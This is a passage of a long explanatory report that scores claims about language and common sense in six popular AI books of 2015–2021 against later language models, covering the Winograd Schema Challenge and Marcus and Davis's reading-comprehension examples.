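# How capability claims in popular AI books of 2015–2021 fared against large language models

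## The books, the systems that followed, and how a claim is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things for which people need intelligence. In the 2010s most of the progress came from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, and publishers brought out many books explaining the new systems to general readers. Researchers who thought the excitement went beyond the results wrote several of these books. They described what computers could not do with language, reasoning and common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge of people, objects and events that readers use to fill in what a text leaves out. Some added that deep learning would never overcome these limits, and some drew on the limits when they told readers how much to worry about dangerous AI. From 2019 onwards large language models, which are neural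 networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, took on many of the same tasks, so the books' claims can now be checked.

Six of the books are worth checking in detail. In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), the computer scientist Hector Levesque defended to a general audience the older style of AI he had spent his career on, which is built on explicit symbols and stored knowledge. *The Book of Why* (2018), by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, set out a mathematics of cause and effect and argued that AI needs it. Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Mackenzie is a science writer; the publisher markets the book to both lay readers and scientists. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took readers with no technical training through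 vision, games and language. For *Rebooting AI* (2019), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, typed questions into the products of the day, from Google to Siri, and printed the responses, which is unusual for a popular book.

*The Road to Conscious Machines* was the second short introduction to AI for general readers by Michael Wooldridge, then head of Oxford's computer science department. It came out on 5 March 2020, according to Hertford College's *Mythbusting guide to artificial intelligence published* (2020). The US edition has the same text but is titled *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*. The latest of the six books is *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur. Larson (2021) argued that AI which generalises from data will keep getting better at narrow tasks without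 coming closer to general intelligence.

This report covers these six books because each makes claims about language or reasoning specific enough to compare with later results. They are a tiny sample, and not a random one. In *Ten Years Away*, a review of Mitchell's book for *Skeptic* magazine, Kassan reports that the library catalogue WorldCat lists over 36,000 books on AI. The six books' authors all doubted the methods of their day, so a poor record for them would not show that enthusiasts did better. The choice is also a little unfair to careful writers such as Marcus and Davis, who printed their questions and so can be proved wrong, unlike someone who made only an uncheckable claim, such as that machines lack wisdom.

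### How a large language model works

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the network's first predictions are random too.

Training then goes through a huge body of text and compares each guess with the token that came next. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right token. The error is 1.39 if *p* was one quarter, 0.69 if it was one half, and close to zero if it was almost one. A procedure called gradient descent works out which way to nudge each parameter to shrink the error slightly, nudges them all, and moves on to the next batch. Recent models go through trillions of tokens this way. The network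 learns whatever it does about grammar and the world because that makes the next token easier to predict, not because anyone typed in rules or facts.

A program produces text by picking one token according to the probabilities, adding it to the end, and running the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. In August 2020 Douglas Summers-Stay ran 157 tests on the model GPT-3 for Marcus and Davis, who had no access of their own. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports that every test used temperature 0, at which the program takes the likeliest token, and all but nine also used 0.7, which allows some randomness. Above 0, the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a single published failure or success is weaker evidence than it looks.

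After this training, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions paired with good replies, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training makes the better-rated ones more probable. For "reasoning models", the rating often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code runs. These models also write out long working before they answer. Many current systems can also search the web and run programs. This matters for claims that learning from text alone would not suffice, since the systems of 2026 do not learn from text alone in quite that sense.

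The main dates are these:

- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. It wrote fluent paragraphs that tended to drift or contradict themselves.
- May 2020: OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and much the same design. It became the standard example of scaling, which means improving a model with more data, a larger network and more computation while leaving the basic method alone. Users could set it a new task by typing in a few examples.
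- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, with further training for conversation. Mitchell, writing in 2025, described it as able to converse in flawless natural language.
- March 2023: GPT-4 followed, and could take images as well as text.
- September 2024: OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Other developers had their own within months.
- Late 2026: the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They often work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps with the help of tools.

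Three of the six books predate all of these systems. The closest case is Marcus and Davis, who say on their updates page that they finalised the text in January 2019, a few weeks before GPT-2. The Santa Fe Institute, in *New book* (2019), announced Mitchell's book on 15 October 2019. Publishers usually need several months to turn a manuscript into a book, so Mitchell may have finished before or after GPT-2. Larson may likewise have finished before or after GPT-3, because Harvard University Press published *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* on 6 April 2021, eleven months after OpenAI described that model.

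| Book | Published | Text finished before GPT-2? | Text finished before GPT-3? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levesque | February 2017 | yes | yes |
| Pearl and Mackenzie | May 2018 | yes | yes |
| Marcus and Davis | September 2019 | yes | yes |
| Mitchell | October 2019 | uncertain | yes |
| Wooldridge | March 2020 | probably not | yes |
| Larson | April 2021 | no | uncertain |

### What earlier scorers of AI predictions found

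People have made confident predictions about AI since the 1950s, and a small literature assesses their accuracy. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known predictions. They asked whether each came true and, separately, whether a reader at the time had good reason to believe it.

The closest case to the six books is Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, whose 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation compared AI research to alchemy. Dreyfus described a cycle of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), he already saw signs of stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving. He argued that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of ordinary language, that people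 rely on context and unconscious processes when they recognise things, and that decent computer chess was a long way off.

Armstrong and colleagues judged that Dreyfus was right about most of this, and for the right reasons, but faulted him for pushing it to extremes. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, that nothing could be done directly towards intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about non-digital ones. By 2014 digital computers had surpassed every human at chess, had won *Jeopardy!*, and could translate most passages at least understandably. Dreyfus had not foreseen that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had described so well.

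Dreyfus described the AI of his time accurately but drew a bad inference about how long that description would hold. The six books could plausibly show the same split, because they share some of his argument. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies behind overconfident AI forecasts. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Mitchell credits one of them to Dreyfus, who called it the first-step fallacy, the belief that success on a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, likened this to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

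Armstrong and colleagues think a reader in 1965 could not have known to listen to Dreyfus. They compare him with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. In their proposal, the organisers, including Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky, expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They were the best experts available and had broken the problem into sensible parts, but they were badly wrong. Dreyfus, an outsider with a combative tone, did much better. So although the six books' authors have strong credentials, these are not much help in deciding which book to believe.

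The record on dates is worse. Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts', and over a third of all the predictions put the arrival 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. Vague targets may be part of the problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) singles out one success, from the 1995 first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human experts. Their forecast used an accepted measure of chess skill, and no such measure exists for common sense.

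Scorers can reach very different results on largely the same predictions. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 separate statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", while 11% could not be classified. Counting "weakly true" as correct gives 42%, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for predictions this specific. In assessments that Kurzweil commissioned himself, 127 of 147 predictions were rated correct, or 86%. The programmer Dan Luu later scored the list behind the 86% and got 7%, as reported in Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 review of a prominent AI sceptic's forecasts. The lists overlap heavily, yet the scores range from 7% to 86%. Differences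 in how literally scorers read a sentence could produce this range without any dishonesty, which is a good reason to set the scoring rules before checking the predictions.

### Five kinds of claim, four verdicts

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions into timelines, scenarios, plans, and general statements about the whole field. Their scheme suits forecasts, but much of the six books describes the systems of the day, and readers easily confuse the two. A different division therefore fits the books better. The examples in the table are invented.

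| Kind of claim | What the author asserts | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status report | Systems of the author's day cannot do something | "No program today can follow the plot of a silent film." |
| Method claim | A named method will not achieve something | "Deep learning will never produce a machine that can hold its own in a debate." |
| Timing claim | An ability is near or far off | "A passable machine-written sonnet is fifty years away." |
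| Claim about a test | Passing a given test would require understanding or common sense | "Only a program with common sense could explain why a joke is funny." |
| Claim in principle | No computer, or no system of a given kind, could ever do something | "No digital computer could compose an original melody." |

Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim *held* if the evidence agrees with its wording. It *partly held* if one part was right and another wrong, or if it was true of only some of the tasks it covered. This verdict merges the "weakly true" and "weakly false" of the Kurzweil exercise, which are hard to tell apart in practice. A claim *failed* if the evidence contradicts it. It *cannot be scored* if no observation would settle it, or if nobody has yet made one that would.

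What counts as a contradiction depends on the kind of claim. Only a system from the author's own time can contradict a status report. If a program in 2023 could follow silent films, the invented sentence in the table was still true when it was written, though a reader who took it as a forecast was misled. A method claim raises two questions, whether the ability arrived and whether the named method produced it. Current language models are entirely deep learning, but a system that also calls a calculator or a search engine is a mixed case, and "partly held" may be the fair verdict on a claim that deep learning *alone* would not be enough.

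Timing claims that give a number are easy to score. Many authors write only that something is "a long way off", so the cut-off for those claims has to be arbitrary. Such a claim failed if systems had the ability within five years of the text, partly held if they had it within ten, and held otherwise.

A machine that passes a test does not refute the claim that passing takes common sense, since the machine may have some. The claim fails if systems pass the test but fail other simple tasks that require the same knowledge. A sceptic's claim about a test can therefore fail because the machines are as shallow as he said.

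A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 2 Dreyfus's Artificial Alchemy*, a forum post of the Dreyfus analysis, pointed out that for claims in principle, "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. One machine that does the thing refutes "no computer could ever do it", but no number of years without such a machine confirms it. For these claims, and for method claims containing "never", "held" can therefore only mean "held up to late 2026".

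The verdicts don't grade an author's reasoning. Luu points out that a forecaster can have sound reasons and still be wrong, while another can be right every time for bad reasons. The Dartmouth organisers had sound reasons but were wrong. An author's reasons need to be assessed separately, particularly where they also support a view about something else.

### Four rules

Each claim is scored as it was originally printed. Dreyfus later stated that he had never called AI achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues set this aside because his 1965 text strongly suggests a limit and because people misremember their own predictions in their own favour. Scoring the printed text can also help an author. Larson's subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, sounds like a claim that human-like AI is impossible in principle, but a reviewer for The Wire notes that in the opening pages he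 disputes the inevitability of true AI, not its possibility. He should therefore not be marked wrong for calling it impossible. New editions don't change a score. Pearl and Mackenzie's publisher scheduled a revised edition of *The Book of Why*, with a new preface, for October 2026, but the claims to score are those of the 2018 edition.

Each claim is dated to when the author finished the text, because AI systems could change even before a book was published. In August 2019, seven months after finalising their text but before publication, Marcus and Davis reran many of their printed examples. Amazon's image-recognition service had improved a good deal on one of two details from a photograph of Julia Child's kitchen. Google Talk to Books, a service that answered questions with passages from books, had got worse on another example. When asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver,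 it returned three passages mentioning Judas Iscariot, down from six in April 2018. Several other results had not changed. The dates for Mitchell and Larson are uncertain by some months, so each gets the benefit of the doubt.

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, another of the five cases, shows why performance and "real understanding" need separate treatment. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions that let him give perfect replies in Chinese, a language he didn't know. He argued that a computer with the same behaviour would understand no more than he did. Armstrong and colleagues observe that this argument puts no limit on what a computer can do. They still extracted testable predictions from the intuitions around it, including that the symbol-based AI of 1980 would not succeed, which they counted as correct. But they warn against the debating trick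 of extending an opponent's claim until it becomes false.

A sensible way to score a claim is to look for the nearest thing the author said a machine would fail to *do*. If there is such a thing, the claim gets a verdict. If the author said only that the machine would not truly understand, the claim can't be scored, no matter how many tests the machine passes. In the same interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Mitchell complains of "wishful mnemonics", the AI researcher Drew McDermott's phrase for names like "read" or "goal" that overstate what a program does. An author who flatly denies that a program "reads" is using the word just as loosely, unless they add what a reader could do that the program can't.

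The last rule concerns contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, which can inflate its score. Every example in a popular book is at risk, because reviewers quote it, bloggers try it out, and the authors may post it themselves. The update page for *Rebooting AI* gives the questions and, for several, the right answer. Marcus and Davis noticed a similar effect in 2019, before large language models were in wide use. Google Talk to Books had become better at naming the seven Horcruxes in the Harry Potter stories. They attributed this to new books that contained an explicit list, so the improvement did not reflect a better understanding of the stories.

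One remedy is to change the items. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) took analogy problems on which language models had reportedly done well, wrote variants of them, and gave the variants to both people and GPT models. Mitchell also wrote one of the six books. The human results help show whether the variants are simply harder. Testers can also use questions written after the model's training data ends, or questions they have kept private. Where only the printed example is available, a correct answer from a recent model is weak evidence of ability, since the model may be repeating what someone posted. A wrong answer is stronger evidence against the model, because it failed despite any help from its training data.

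## Pronoun puzzles as a test of common sense: Hector Levesque

Years before they wrote their books, Levesque and Ernest Davis helped design a test for common sense in machines. In his book, Levesque recommends it to general readers as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a program has to convince a human judge, in a typed conversation, that it is a person. The newer test asks what a pronoun refers to. Its best-known question is what is too big in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small".

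Researchers call such a pair a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. His 1972 thesis had a pair about city councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. In 2010 Levesque proposed building a test from these pairs. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history of the test, says that Davis then wrote most of the questions, at about three schemas an hour. The collection researchers usually use has 273 sentences. People got 92% right in a 2015 study that used 143 of the items.

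A valid pair has to meet six conditions:

- The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
- Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun that could stand for either.
- The natural reading of the pronoun differs between the two sentences.
- The meaning of a single word does not settle the matter. A pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic, is out, since pills can't be pregnant.
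- Words that often occur together do not settle it either. A racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is out, since "racecar" and "fast" go together in ordinary text. A delivery truck is acceptable.
- Both sentences sound natural, and ideally a reader does not even notice the ambiguity.

It is often hard to tell whether a pair meets these conditions. Other researchers later found that word association was enough to resolve the pronoun in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Word association is enough here because people talk about repairing roofs but not trees.

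The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and offers two answers, so guessing scores 50% on average, as does any shortcut that ignores the changed word. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other. A system can score well above 50% only if its answers depend on the changed word in the right way.

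### Why Levesque expected training on data to fail

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern considered the strong claim that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense. They settled for the weaker claim that it is behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. No test score could refute the weaker claim, because it is about how we judge people. But they also wrote that a system would need commonsense knowledge of space, time, emotions, social life and much else to pass, and evidence can count against that claim.

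Levesque and his co-authors thought a large collection of text would not help much with these puzzles. "Give" and "receive" turn up in similar contexts, yet swapping one for the other changes which person the pronoun refers to. In the puzzle about the councillors, they called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could flip the answer. They thought the most likely route to success was explicitly stored knowledge, with procedures for reasoning over it.

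Levesque's book builds this into a general account of intelligence. The blog review *Real and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes him defining intelligence as making effective use of what one knows to get what one wants. A program can produce the outward behaviour without using any knowledge, so Levesque distinguishes between "making it and faking it". He thought the Turing test rewarded faking, because a machine asked how tall it is has to lie, and contest entrants get through short conversations with jokes and evasions.

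Levesque's case against relying on training data is about rare events. He imagines a trillion numbers, nearly all of them tiny, whose average is 100,000 because a thousand of them are around 100 trillion each. Someone who draws numbers at random gets an average of 12 after five draws, 100 after ten, about 1,000 after a million and 10,000 after a billion. The estimate repeatedly seems to settle while it is still far too low. Similarly, if a system learns only from samples, those samples may never include the rare cases that matter most. Marshall's review for 3:AM Magazine, *Back To The Real AI*, retells the book's example of a driver caught in a white-out, when snow hides everything and ordinary driving routines become dangerous. The driver slows down and remembers a news story about someone in the same position. Levesque doubted that more training on ordinary driving produces this ability,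 and thought that "a completely new mechanism" was at work, one that draws on background knowledge.

The arithmetic is right, but it is a poor model of language in one respect. Common sentences carry information about rare ones, whereas the small numbers in Levesque's collection carry none about the next enormous one. A program's training text may never mention a trophy in a suitcase but contain thousands of sentences about sofas that wouldn't go through doors and feet that were too big for shoes. Only a test can show whether this is enough to answer a new question, and the schemas were a good test because their designers had tried to rule out every pair that a familiar phrase would solve.

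Marcus and Davis used a schema to make a similar point. In the chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, they ask who "she" is in "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer." It is the aunt, but it would be Elsie if the sentence ended "but she didn't get an answer". They accept that statistics can settle some other ambiguities in the sentence, such as whether "tried" means attempted or put on trial. But they argue that working out the pronoun takes two pieces of background knowledge. One is that the person who places a call is not the one who answers it. The other is a rule associated with the philosopher H. P. Grice, that speakers try to say something new, and nobody needs to be told that a caller did not answer her own call. Marcus and Davis conclude that "Deep learning can't even begin to tackle this sort of problem." They finished the text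 in January 2019, apart from late edits.

### From guessing to 90%

The test had only one formal contest, at an AI conference in 2016. Six systems answered 60 pronoun questions taken from published texts, which the organisers intended as a preliminary round before the schemas themselves. The best entry, a neural network, got 58%. Most of the others were closer to the approach Levesque favoured. Their builders had supplied the knowledge needed for the published examples, and the systems did no better than chance on new questions. The company Nuance had offered $25,000 for near-human accuracy but withdrew the prize in 2018. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) puts human accuracy at 92–96%.

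Kocijan and colleagues collected the later scores on the 273 sentences:

| Date | System | Score | Extra training on similar items? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Purpose-built language model | 63.7% | no |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | no |
| May 2019 | BERT | 72.5% | yes |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | 90.1% | yes, on WinoGrande |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% | no |

Much of the rise came from pretraining, the first stage of training, on ordinary text. A pretrained model can answer a schema without being adapted to the task. The tester writes the sentence twice, once with "the trophy" in place of "it" and once with "the suitcase", and counts the version the model gives a higher probability as its answer.

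Researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his collaborators fine-tuned BERT, a Google network that learns by filling in hidden words. They used Wikipedia passages with a noun hidden and hand-written pronoun questions that were easier than true schemas. BERT's score rose to 72.5%, from the 60.3% another group had measured without fine-tuning. That was only about five more correct answers than GPT-2, which had not been fine-tuned.

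Scores also depended on how the question was posed. In 2018, on a benchmark that presented schemas as true-or-false inferences, BERT-based systems did no better than always giving the most common answer. Kocijan's group turned these items back into choices between two nouns, and by June 2019 another group had reached 89%.

The 90.1% in November came after training on many more examples. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 schema-like sentences, named the collection WinoGrande, and used it to fine-tune RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. They also meant WinoGrande to be a harder test. To remove giveaways, they repeatedly trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and threw out sentences that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, which left about 12,000. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on this version, compared with 94% for people, but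 by 2021 another system had reached 91.3%.

The filter also damaged the paired design by often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the surviving sentences had no twin. Without the twin, a shortcut that ignores the key word can succeed more than half the time. Some sentences also contain their own answer. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

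Comparable scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and they would not be very informative. The 2019–2021 results were already close to human accuracy, and the questions and answers have been on the open web for about fifteen years. The Elsie sentence has a similar problem because it closely resembles schemas printed in 2012, such as one in which Jane knocks on Susan's door and "she" doesn't answer or, in the other version, doesn't get an answer. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and withheld them, so a score on those would be more informative.

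Marcus and Davis's method claim *failed*. Fine-tuned deep learning reached 90.1% on problems of exactly this sort two months after their book came out, and GPT-3 came close the next year without fine-tuning. The claim also fails as a description of the systems of January 2019, because the 2018 model's score of 63.7%, though poor, was a beginning. That score is about 174 correct answers, where a guesser would average 136 or 137. Even if the model got all 37 of the easy association items right, it must have answered 137 of the other 236 correctly, and a guesser would do that well less than one time in a hundred.

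Levesque's broader claim, about method, *partly held*. He was right that samples can leave out rare cases that matter, but wrong to infer that more training would not help with unfamiliar cases, at least of the kind he had helped design. His preferred alternative also did worse than training. One researcher's reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared the sentences. The reasoning worked fairly well, but nobody had a good way to give the program the knowledge it needed.

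### What passing turned out to show

Davis, Marcus and Leora Morgenstern, the third designer of the test, wrote the 2022 history with Kocijan and Thomas Lukasiewicz. They accepted that machines had largely beaten the challenge but concluded that this does not show that the machines have common sense. They wrote that it had been a mistake to assume a system needs commonsense knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to.

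Kocijan and colleagues' best evidence comes from follow-up questions. Several groups wrote correct and incorrect explanations for the answers to schemas, and found that models which chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. Someone who knows why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase should find this easy. Elazar and colleagues also changed the task's format, training and scoring to remove unintended help, and the models' accuracy fell significantly. That experiment covered only models with supervised training on the task, and Kocijan and colleagues note that it does not explain the later successes of systems without such training, such as GPT-3. They are less careful when they say that WinoGrande scores rose despite little progress in commonsense reasoning, because they give no measurement of that progress.

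The claim that a system would need common sense to pass the test therefore *failed*. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern had made the claim about any system, so one family of shallow systems with near-human scores is enough to refute it, whatever is true of the models of 2026. A strict reader could object that no system had quite passed, since 90.1% is still a little below the human 92%, but the test's designers did not make that objection.

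Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had warned them at the start. In an email to Davis on 5 February 2011, he predicted that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that met it without solving the problem of understanding. He liked Winograd's sentences but thought they were one type of example among thousands. He wrote that a prize would attract engineers looking for tricks that worked on this narrow task, and that nobody would take up the larger one.

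Kocijan and colleagues say that Hofstadter and the other early doubters were all correct, which is a little generous to Hofstadter. He was right about the outcome, but the narrow tricks he expected mostly did badly. Systems fitted to the published examples were no better than chance in 2016. Scores rose because of general pretraining, which was not invented to solve pronoun puzzles, and GPT-3 reached 88.3% without any specific training on them. The fine-tuned systems of 2019 fit Hofstadter's description better. Ed Hovy, another researcher, came closer to predicting what happened when he told Morgenstern in April 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

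Levesque and colleagues had seen this danger in another test, the captcha, a distorted string of digits that websites use to keep programs out. People need some kind of thought to read one, but in their 2012 paper they could imagine a program doing just as well after learning from an enormous database of distorted digits. They judged the task too narrow to support a general conclusion. Eight years later the same objection applied to their own test, because a program could have learned from an enormous database of text.

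Any test that stands in for a larger ability has this weakness. People who can answer a schema tend to know about luggage and phone calls, because they use that knowledge to answer, but a machine may get its answers some other way. The schemas also covered less of common sense than the designers had hoped. Only one involved reasoning about what someone believes about another person's beliefs, and hardly any drew on practical crafts such as knitting. Wider coverage would have helped with this, but a system trained on pronoun questions could still have answered a larger set without the knowledge it was meant to test.

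### Whether the standard moved

People often accuse AI sceptics of raising their standards each time a machine meets them. That accusation is unusually easy to check for this test, because its designers published their criteria in 2012, when no system did much better than chance.

Some of those terms support it. To pass, a program needed near-human accuracy on two-way choices and did not have to explain its answers. The designers preferred stored knowledge, but wrote "so be it" if statistical methods over large collections of text worked better. A reader in 2012 would reasonably have expected them to be impressed by 90%. Their conclusion added that nobody taking the test could hide behind verbal tricks, and that a few minutes of testing would reveal a good deal.

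But the same paper says that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing that simulates reasoning, would not conform to "the spirit of the test". In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) returned to the point, asking what it means if "cheap tricks" can produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. So the designers had distinguished passing from understanding before language models passed the test. But the test was attractive because nobody would need to look inside the machine, which does not fit well with a "spirit" that depended on what was inside.

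The charge that Davis and Morgenstern moved the standard fails on the main point. They said that the machines had passed and that they themselves had been wrong to expect this to require common sense. Moving the standard would have meant denying that the machines had passed, or that a pass was ever supposed to mean much.

A smaller version of the claim survives. Davis and his co-authors gave up the test but still held that machines lacked common sense. They proposed that systems instead read long documents and answer questions in their own words, carry out new tasks from spoken or written instructions, or face an examiner who probes their understanding. These are probably better measures of common sense than pronoun puzzles, but they need a human judge, which the schemas were meant to avoid. Because two judges can disagree about the same answers, these tests make the view that machines lack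 common sense much harder to refute.

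## Questions about a children's story: Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis

Davis had tried quizzing machines about a text three years before he and his co-authors gave up on pronoun puzzles. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, the fourth chapter of *Rebooting AI*, he and Marcus used a scene from a children's book to show how much readers fill in without noticing. Davis has put the chapter online, so anyone can check its questions.

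The scene comes from *Farmer Boy* by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Almanzo, who is nine, has found a wallet full of money in the street, and his father guesses that it belongs to a Mr. Thompson. Almanzo finds him in a shop and asks whether he has lost a pocketbook, an old word for a wallet. Mr. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and says with relief that the boy didn't steal any. Marcus and Davis ask five questions:

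- Why did Mr. Thompson slap his pocket?
- Did he know he had lost his wallet before Almanzo spoke?
- When Almanzo says "Is this it?", what is he talking about?
- Which character came close to losing $1,500?
- Was any money missing from the wallet?

The answer to the first question depends on several things that Wilder leaves out. People usually keep wallets in their pockets, so Mr. Thompson assumes that his is there until Almanzo's question gives him a reason to doubt it. He slaps his pocket to check, because people tend to check at once when they learn that they may be wrong about something important, and they can feel a wallet through a pocket. When he then shouts "Yes, I have!", the reader works out that the pocket was empty.

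Marcus and Davis found the same gaps in a *New York Times* item from 25 April 2017, which would have been Ella Fitzgerald's 100th birthday. In it, a saxophonist who had played alongside her in 1990 compares her to a vintage bottle of wine. The item doesn't say whether she was alive in 1860, but a reader can work out that she was born in 1917 and knows that nobody is alive before their birth. A reader can also tell whether the saxophonist ever met her and whether he thought she was an alcoholic drink. WolframAlpha, a service that computes answers from built-in databases, had Fitzgerald's birth and death dates, but it interpreted "Was Ella Fitzgerald alive in 1960?" as "Is Ella Fitzgerald alive?" and answered no.

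Their other main example is the word "not". Someone had asked Siri for the nearest fast food restaurant that was not McDonald's, and Siri listed three branches of McDonald's. Marcus and Davis argued that learning which words go together helps little here, because nothing about Wendy's or Burger King is associated with "not". A conventional program would list the nearby restaurants and remove every McDonald's. They thought deep learning had been built to avoid such operations.

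### What the chapter claims

The chapter mixes descriptions of 2019 with forecasts, sometimes on the same page:

| Claim | Kind |
| --- | --- |
| No AI yet devised could reliably answer questions like those about the wallet | Status report |
| Asking Alexa to compare two newspapers' coverage of the president, or whether a doctor missed something in a patient's charts, is "just fantasy" for now | Status report |
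| Nobody can yet automate the reading of contracts, scientific articles or financial reports | Status report |
| "Not" is surprisingly hard for deep learning, and a full treatment of it is far outside the scope of current approaches | Status report |
| Robust machine reading is "a fairly distant prospect" | Timing claim |
| "Deep learning is not going to solve this problem" | Method claim |
| You can't ask a deep learning system what would have happened if Mr. Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket | Method claim |

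None of these claims rules out success in principle. Marcus and Davis write of getting a machine to reason flexibly about such a passage, "We don't think this is impossible". They also admit that no other approach, including the older symbolic methods, had really worked either.

Marcus and Davis ran their own small test of the *Farmer Boy* passage on 16 November 2018. They entered it into the leading model on the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's public website and asked four questions, which were plainer than the five in print. The model correctly answered how much money was in the wallet and who owned it. But when asked what was in the wallet, it replied "counted the money", and it wrongly named Mr. Thompson as the person who found it.

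When Marcus and Davis tried again on 10 August 2019, the model got the same two questions right and the same two wrong. WolframAlpha still failed the Fitzgerald question. Google Search could now list the current Supreme Court justices, which it had got wrong in 2018, but when they asked who was on the court in 1980, it highlighted John Jay, the first chief justice. The products had changed little, but these reruns are weak evidence about deep learning in general, because WolframAlpha relies on stored data and hand-built techniques, and Marcus and Davis did not include GPT-2, which was six months old by then.

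### Short passages

Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists no later test of the *Farmer Boy* passage, though it covers experiments up to July 2025. A good substitute is a newspaper story that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed in 1976 as a target for programs that understand language. He wrote 25 questions about the story, in which robbers push a furniture salesman named Hug down a lift shaft and try to crush him with the lift.

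In *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021) asked GPT-3 McCarthy's questions. The best version, which had extra training in following instructions, got 21 of the 25 right, though they thought about five of those answers were arguable, so a harsh marker might give it 16. It was good at things Marcus and Davis had said machines could not do. It explained that Mr. Hug handed over the money because he was afraid the robbers would kill him, and it often drew on background knowledge not in the story.

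GPT-3 also handled a figurative use of the word "elephant". Marcus and Davis had quoted a patient who, when asked about chest pain, said it had felt like an elephant was sitting on him, and they expected a machine to mistake this for rambling about large mammals. Summers-Stay and colleagues used a story in which a boy sees his friend's huge dog and tells her that she has an elephant, not a dog. GPT-3 answered that this wasn't true and that the boy said it because the dog's size surprised him.

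GPT-3 was much worse when a question was misleading or took several steps. When asked why there was an aeroplane in the furniture store, it replied that the aeroplane was a display. A hint that it could say there was not enough information fixed these errors, but also stopped it from speculating on most of the "what if" questions. It also had some trouble with "not". For example, when asked who was not in the store during the robbery, it named one of the robbers.

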